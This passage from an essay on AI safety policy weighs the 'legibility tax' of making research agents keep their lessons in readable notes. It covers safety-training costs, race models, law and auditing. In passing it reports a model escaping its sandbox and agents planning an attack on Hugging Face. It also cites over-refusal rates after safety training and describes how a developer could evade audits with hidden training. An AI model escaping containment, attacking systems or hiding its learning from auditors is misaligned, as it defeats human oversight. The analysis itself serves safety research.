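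Training GPT-3 to follow instructions had a negative alignment tax for most customers, since it made the model more useful to them. Evaluators preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original had not been trained to follow instructions. A readability requirement has no similar direct benefit for customers, who rarely see an automated researcher's notes.

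The problem returned with models trained to reason at length, where researchers call it the safety tax. Training such a model to refuse harmful requests can impair its reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several remedies. During safety training, one method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Others build better examples of safe reasoning.

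Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, correct the direction of each training step. Let g_s be the change to the weights that would improve safety and g_r the change that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, their dot product g_s · g_r is negative. The method replaces g_s with

g̃_s = g_s − [ min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ] · g_r

In a model with only two weights, g_r = (1, 0) might be the change that improves reasoning and g_s = (−1, 2) the change that improves safety. The two changes conflict because they move the first weight in opposite directions, and their dot product is −1. The formula gives g̃_s = (0, 2), which leaves the first weight alone and keeps the whole change to the second. If the changes do not conflict, the formula leaves g_s as it is. The formula fully protects reasoning only when training steps are extremely small, so real steps can still do some damage.

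Sun and colleagues tested the method on reasoning models from DeepSeek. The table shows the models' average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The middle column gives the range for five other safety training methods.

| Model size (parameters) | Before safety training | Other methods | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5–46.0 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 60.0–63.5 | 64.8 |
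| 14 billion | 73.4 | 64.4–72.6 | 73.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points with SAVeR² and between 2.0 and 5.6 points with the other methods. SAVeR² raised the model's average safety score from 44 to 93. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. SAVeR² also trains models on reasoning problems, which may explain why two of them improved.

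On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The averages don't show this loss, which would matter to an automated researcher. The 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly on the same test, so the loss may be partly chance.

A larger drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests. On three sets of harmless prompts, most of which looked like harmful ones, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% before SAVeR² and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced refusals to 22.3%, but it also lowered the model's average score on two safety tests from 99.0 to 96.1. The table seems to report the version that refused 47.7%, since the safety scores are identical. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals because few of their requests look dangerous, but an automated researcher that designs tests for hacking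 or deception would see more than they would.

### A loss that the developer wanted

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before publishing the weights in November 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep general coding skill, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%.

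The 9.5-point loss is a poor guide to the size of an alignment tax, because Moonshot wanted the model to lose hacking ability. A tax would be an unwanted loss, for example in ordinary programming. To measure it, Moonshot would have to compare the two versions on other tasks. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, but the comparison also needs the other version's score. Some of the hacking loss is also unwanted, because companies use the same skills to find flaws in their own software.

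The case does show how much ability can survive when a developer leaves out the most relevant data. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so the data cuts removed about a sixth of the new model's improvement. The strict version of the readability requirement also leaves out relevant data, the agent's own logs. If other training teaches much of the same judgment, the loss could be similarly modest. But research judgment may overlap less with published papers than hacking skill does with general coding.

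### How a small loss could grow

Most of the costs described so far reduce what a model can do at a given time. If safety training makes a model 1% less accurate, it stays 1% less accurate until the developer changes the model. A readability requirement instead affects how much an agent gains from each experiment, and those gains help produce the next improvement.

Suppose a developer's research ability grows by a share r in each round of research, and the requirement removes a share τ of that growth. After n rounds, the developer's ability relative to that of an unrestricted rival is

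[ (1 + r(1 − τ)) / (1 + r) ]ⁿ

If the rival improves by 50% each round (r) and the requirement removes 10% of the developer's improvement (τ), the developer is at 97% of the rival's level after one round and 71% after ten. A fixed performance tax of 10% would be worse at first but would keep the developer at 90%.

The same gap looks much smaller when measured in time. The restricted developer needs 10.9 rounds to reach the level that its rival reaches in ten. If each round takes two months, the restricted developer is a little under two months behind after 20 months. The delay keeps growing but stays at about 9% of the time elapsed.

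The formula also assumes that automated researchers produce all the progress. If they produce only a share f, τ becomes f · τ. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. If f were 26%, the developer in the example would be at 92% of its rival's level after ten rounds instead of 71%. As agents take over more of the work, the figure would fall towards 71%.

Nobody has measured τ over several rounds of real research, and it could be zero. Liu and colleagues' two tests of combined learning showed no loss that could accumulate. The load-balancing result is more concerning, because using notes alone took twice as many experiments. Nobody knows whether such a difference would persist from one project to the next.

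Two features of the requirement would limit the growth. A developer could still use its agents' discoveries, such as a better training method, because applying them to the next model does not require training it on the agents' logs. The developer would also still have the logs, so if it later decided that the rule was too burdensome, it could train on years of stored experience and recover some of the lost judgment. However, old data are less effective for training, and the developer could not regain the lost time.

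Other taxes can accumulate too. A smaller, more monitorable model may make fewer discoveries, which would slow the development of its successor. Leike argues that automated alignment research can bear a heavy tax, but this holds only if the performance tax doesn't rise much from one generation of AI systems to the next. The readability requirement is more prone to this problem because each experiment adds to what an agent could learn from its own work, so a tax that was negligible after 200 experiments might be substantial after 20,000.

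### The costs under Leike's three headings

In the table, performance includes any extra compute needed at run time. An empty cell means there is no measurement to report, not that the cost is zero.

| Safety measure | Performance | Development | Time to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability requirement, strict version | No loss on two mathematical tasks; twice as many experiments on load balancing; best kernel took 71% longer to run | | |
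| Checkable answers, original game (2024) | Accuracy of about 60% instead of 80% | | |
| Checkable answers, separate translator (2026) | Accuracy of 56.9% instead of 57.0%, plus an extra call per translated answer | | |
| More monitorable reasoning (2025) | Slightly lower ability at equal compute, or more compute for equal ability | | |
| Human-feedback training, InstructGPT | Losses in translation and question answering, mostly recovered | Roughly 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost | About 9 months, later 3 |
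| Safety training of reasoning models, SAVeR² (2026) | From a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 0.7 on average scores; 1.3 points lost on MMLU by the largest model; harmless prompts refused up from 4.7% to 22.3% or more | 500 training steps on 1,024 chips for the largest model | |
| Removal of cyberattack data, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Intended loss only: 81% instead of 90.5% on a hacking test | | |

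## Whether competing developers would accept the cost

Even a developer without rivals would probably keep many of its agents' lessons in text, because readable notes make agents easier to repair and to move to a new model. It would have less reason to also give up weight updates. If a rival is close behind, even a modest disadvantage from keeping lessons readable would gradually eliminate a developer's lead, so few developers are likely to accept the strict version of the requirement unless it also binds their competitors. A shared rule would be hard to enforce, since a useful weight update can cost as little as a few hundred dollars.

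### What a developer gains without a rule

Readable notes help a developer's own engineers in the same way they help an auditor. If a bad note makes an agent waste compute, an engineer can delete the note and check the agent's next few proposals the same afternoon.

Notes also carry over when the developer changes models. If all the agents run on one frozen model, the developer has only one model to test and can serve it more cheaply.

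The notes are worth stealing because they are portable. Mistral Large did better with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5 than with its own, and a rival's agents could benefit from a stolen file in the same way. A stolen adapter, by contrast, is useless without its base model. Notes on 10,000 experiments, at 100 tokens each, would take up about 4 megabytes, which is small enough to email. Developers already guard this kind of knowledge. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". A company with the same worry might let very few people read its agents' notes, which would make them less useful for audits.

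Readable memory might also prevent some incidents that halt research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. A developer whose research runs at 90% of full speed loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so it would make more progress overall if readable memory prevented two one-month halts a year. Whether it would is speculative, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face planned the attack on a readable message board that nobody read in time.

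Some writers on AI safety use the term "alignment windfall" for a measure that makes AI safer and also pays for itself within about a year. Their standard example is human-feedback training, which produced models that customers preferred. Readable notes seem to qualify too. But the strict version of the requirement also bans weight updates, which puts a developer at a disadvantage wherever training would help. A developer that keeps full notes and also trains on them avoids this disadvantage and still gets most of the benefit of the notes.

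A laboratory that found a way to run text-only agents with no loss of performance would have a commercial reason to keep the method secret, and its competitors would go on assuming that such agents perform much worse. Published comparisons, such as the one in which Liu and colleagues replaced test-time training with two text memories, could therefore change developers' choices even without a rule requiring readable records. Outside pressure can also change these choices, since a law can make the unsafe option more expensive and a company with a good safety record may find it easier to recruit.

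### How hard it would be to replace text memory

Early choices could also lead developers to keep using text memory. Suppose the leading developers spend two years building around it. Their agents share notes, their engineers use the notes for debugging, and their monitoring software searches them. A developer that later wanted to store its lessons in weights would have to replace all these tools, so the new method would need to be enough better to justify the switch. Readable chains of thought already have some protection of this kind. A model could in principle reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, but developers now depend on reading the reasoning, so they would want a larger gain in ability before giving it up.

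This protection has limits, because a developer makes the switch once and benefits every month afterwards. If the switch took three months of research effort and made research 10% faster, the developer would make up that effort in 30 months, or in ten months if research became 30% faster.

A developer can also start updating weights without discarding its notes. Fast-Slow Training uses both, and the tools built around text would keep working. Path dependence therefore protects the notes much better than it protects the ban on weight updates. It could also work against text, since Cursor has already built its testing and release process around frequent weight updates.

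### How long a lead would last

Suppose developer A is four months ahead of developer B, meaning that B needs four months to reach A's present position. A obeys the requirement, which slows its research by a fraction t, and B does not. B catches up after T months, where

(T − 4) / (1 − t) = T, so T = 4 / t

Without the rule, A would reach the meeting point in T − 4 months, four months before B. The rule multiplies this time by 1/(1 − t), so A loses its lead after 40 months if t is 10%, and after about 13 months if t is 30%.

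If research speeds up further research, whether A's lead disappears sooner depends on who benefits from the speed-up. If it comes from published methods or better chips, both developers get it at once, and B can close a gap of four months' work in less than four months. If each developer's speed-up comes only from its own discoveries, A gets every speed-up first. B then still needs T = 4/t months to catch up, because the formula's only assumption about the pace of research is that both developers would work equally fast at the same stage.

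| Slowdown from the rule | Steady pace, or each developer speeds up through its own discoveries | Both developers' pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 months | 30 months |
| 10% | 40 months | 21 months |
| 30% | 13 months | 10 months |

In the last column, A starts ahead by four months of work at today's pace.

A would lose its lead sooner if the slowdown grew. Suppose the requirement slows agent-led research by 30% and does not affect other research. If the share of A's research led by agents stays at 26%, as Anthropic estimated for itself in August, t is about 8% and the lead lasts 51 months. If that share rises steadily from 26% to 100% over two years, the lead lasts 22 months.

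A could still win a short race despite a 10% slowdown. If the first developer to reach some threshold wins, as in one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, A would win as long as B needed less than 40 months to get there. Fast progress therefore doesn't always make the rule harder for the leading developer to accept.

It is uncertain how strongly research will speed up further research. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines one factor that could limit this effect. Many improvements to training methods help little in small experiments and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times the compute. Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore depends on having more chips, which makes an explosion driven by software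 alone less likely. Davidson thinks the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

The example also shows that an agent that could tell which small gains will grow would save its developer a great deal of compute. An agent that had seen only small runs would record the design as a 10% gain and might never try it again.

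### Better algorithms and more chips

Research agents look for better algorithms, which have become a main source of competitive advantage. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A requirement that slowed automated researchers would therefore slow the work that makes one developer's models better than another's. It would also slow the most valuable part of that work, deciding which problems are worth working on, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as the task of the company's most senior staff.

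More chips could make up for some of the loss. Suppose better algorithms make training four times as efficient each year. A developer whose research is 10% slower would make training about 3.5 times as efficient (4^0.9). To train an equally good model, it would need 15% more compute than its rival after one year and 52% more after three. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a developer with many more chips than its rivals could keep up despite the requirement for some time. A smaller company that competes through clever methods would find this much harder.

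In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike warns that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who rent models can easily switch. One of Leike's examples is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, although the products also differed in other ways. A readability requirement would affect customers only indirectly, because it delays the next product and leaves the current one unchanged. The developer would have more time to respond, but it might not notice the delay until it had built up.

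### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between safety and speed as a game. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

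The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. Consider teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s · e more than letting a rival succeed. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

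s = μ / (e · n)

If μ is at least e · n, every team chooses complete safety.

On this scale, complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, while capabilities range over μ points. The tax is therefore 1/μ of that range. The table shows the chance of disaster under a small tax and a large one, calculated using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e = 1.

| Tax, as a share of the range of capabilities | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
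|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 25% | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 100% | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, whether teams accept the tax depends on its size relative to the differences in capability between them. Two bitter rivals who know nothing about each other will accept it in full if it is at most half the range of capabilities, but five will do so only if it is at most a fifth. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to complete safety, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. Much like developer A, it gives up its lead to take precautions and stops once the lead is gone.

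Information about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous. This is a concern because OpenAI and Anthropic both published records of their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, in late 2026. Each company now knows more about the other's progress. When enmity is low, however, information can make the race safer. With two teams, a tax of 100% and enmity e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything.

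The model is too simple to predict what real developers would do. It describes one race with one winner, in which precautions bring no commercial benefit. Disaster is also certain in the model if a team takes no precautions, whereas a developer that ignored the readability requirement would still have other safeguards. Measured values of the legibility tax range from zero to a doubling of the number of experiments, so nobody can say which row of the table fits best. Armstrong and colleagues' suggestions for coordination are easier to apply. They include building trust, merging projects and agreeing on limits, all of which would let teams choose more safety than they do at the model's equilibrium.

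### What developers have accepted so far

Developers have recently accepted some large sacrifices for safety, mostly after something had gone wrong. Besides the pause in training, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought in August, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The company was short of compute at the time. By September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

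Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

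These decisions show that a leading developer will accept a penalty of 10 or 20% when the danger is recent and visible. They are weaker evidence that developers would accept a readability requirement, because a pause is temporary and a monitor does not limit what an agent can learn. The strict version of the requirement would restrict learning for as long as it applied, and its benefits would be hard to see because nobody can observe the bad lessons it prevented. Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro is not a closer parallel, since Moonshot wanted the model to lose that ability.

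Companies have said more about readable reasoning than about readable memory. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that OpenAI aims not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on its models' chains of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reflects what it is doing. The company will publish monitorability results for new frontier reasoning models, but only for as long as monitoring chains of thought remains an important part of its safety strategy.

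*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) asks the whole industry for similar restraint. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, writing in a personal capacity. The paper recommends that developers consider monitorability when they decide whether to train or release a model. If monitorability declines during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. A developer that adopts a new architecture without readable reasoning might explain the decision in the model's system card, the safety document published with a release. The paper does not recommend a firm commitment, because training the reasoning directly might sometimes make models safer.

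The same approach could work for memory. A developer could report in each system card whether its research agents had learned through text, weight updates or both, and how much performance it would have lost by using text alone. Reporting this would be a very small burden and would provide the measurements that are now missing, without requiring anyone to give up weight updates.

OpenAI has a direct interest in the question because its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. Readable memory is one such way. Existing products give mixed evidence on whether developers would accept the cost. Cursor trains on its users' sessions, which stores what is learned in model weights rather than readable records, while OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users.

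Competition may also be moving out of public view. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that kept a model internal would lose sales but could still use it for research, so its competitive position would depend more on how fast its agents learned. The legibility tax would then matter more, and fewer outsiders could see what the agents were doing.

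### Whether all developers could follow one rule

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes safety standards that all leading developers would follow. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the argument. A developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. At each new level of capability, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model.

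A readability requirement would fit into such a check, since an agent that keeps its lessons in text gives monitors more to read. But OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need in order to pass. An agreement would also have to name who reviews that evidence and who can order a pause.

Shared limits can push developers towards methods the limits don't cover. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on pretraining alone could encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning instead, with new alignment risks. Three Claude Sonnet models with almost identical pretraining loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so models can become more capable with little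 change in pretraining loss. A narrowly written readability rule would encourage the same kind of substitution, because developers could train a retriever instead of the main model, or train the agent's successor on its logs.

### What the law requires

Existing law mostly leaves open where an agent may keep what it learns. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not AI research, and it exempts research and development on a model before its release. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess serious risks, including those that arise during development, but the Act does not require them to keep what a model learns in readable form.

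California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, comes closer because it covers internal use. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using these models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A developer could comply even if its agents kept everything they learned in their weights, as long as it assessed the risk.

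The California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold, so a company could run its automated researchers on a very capable model that is exempt from these duties. A readability law would need a different trigger, such as the share of a developer's research that agents lead.

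### How an outsider could check

Under the strict version, an auditor has to confirm that the weights have not changed. The developer could start by computing a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes and reveals nothing about the weights. If the fingerprint is the same a month later, the registered file is unchanged.

The auditor must also know that the agents were using that file. She could pick random calls from the agents' logs and have the developer run them again on the registered weights while she watched. She would then compare the probabilities the model gave to its words with those in the log. An undeclared adapter would shift the probabilities. Rounding also causes small differences, because AI chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so she would have to allow some tolerance.

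The reviewed-text version is harder to check because the weights are supposed to change. The developer would register a fingerprint of every approved document before training, record the order in which the model read them, and save the weights at regular points. The auditor could repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether each led from one saved version to the next. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches and the developer slipped unreviewed logs into ten of them. Repeating 200 stretches would give the auditor about an 89% chance of including at least one of the ten, but would take a fifth as much compute as the original training. Repeating only 20 would reduce the chance to about 18%.

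Even if these checks worked perfectly, they would cover only the models that a developer declares. The developer could secretly train another copy on its agents' logs and let that copy choose the experiments. Regulators hoping to catch secret training have often looked to large clusters of chips, which are hard to hide. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) argues that Anthropic's figures weaken this plan, because frontier models now need less training compute than many proposed agreements assumed. A reply points out that the figures cover most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest may have used more. Either way, secret training is a much worse problem for a readability rule, because a whole TTT-Discover run cost about $500 and no system for monitoring chips would detect it.

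Someone inside the company would have a better chance of noticing a violation. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's October assessment shows the value and limits of such access, since METR could publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them. Secrecy might be less of a problem for a readability rule, because rivals would need to know whether the fingerprints matched and whether the logs were complete, and neither answer would reveal a research result.

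Evaluators with this access could also trace each training run on the company's computers back to a proposal, which should be either in the agents' logs or from a member of staff. If many good ideas came from neither, an undeclared agent might be choosing them. But by Anthropic's estimate, none of its research was fully autonomous in August, and as long as people take part in every project, a company could present a hidden agent's ideas as its staff's.
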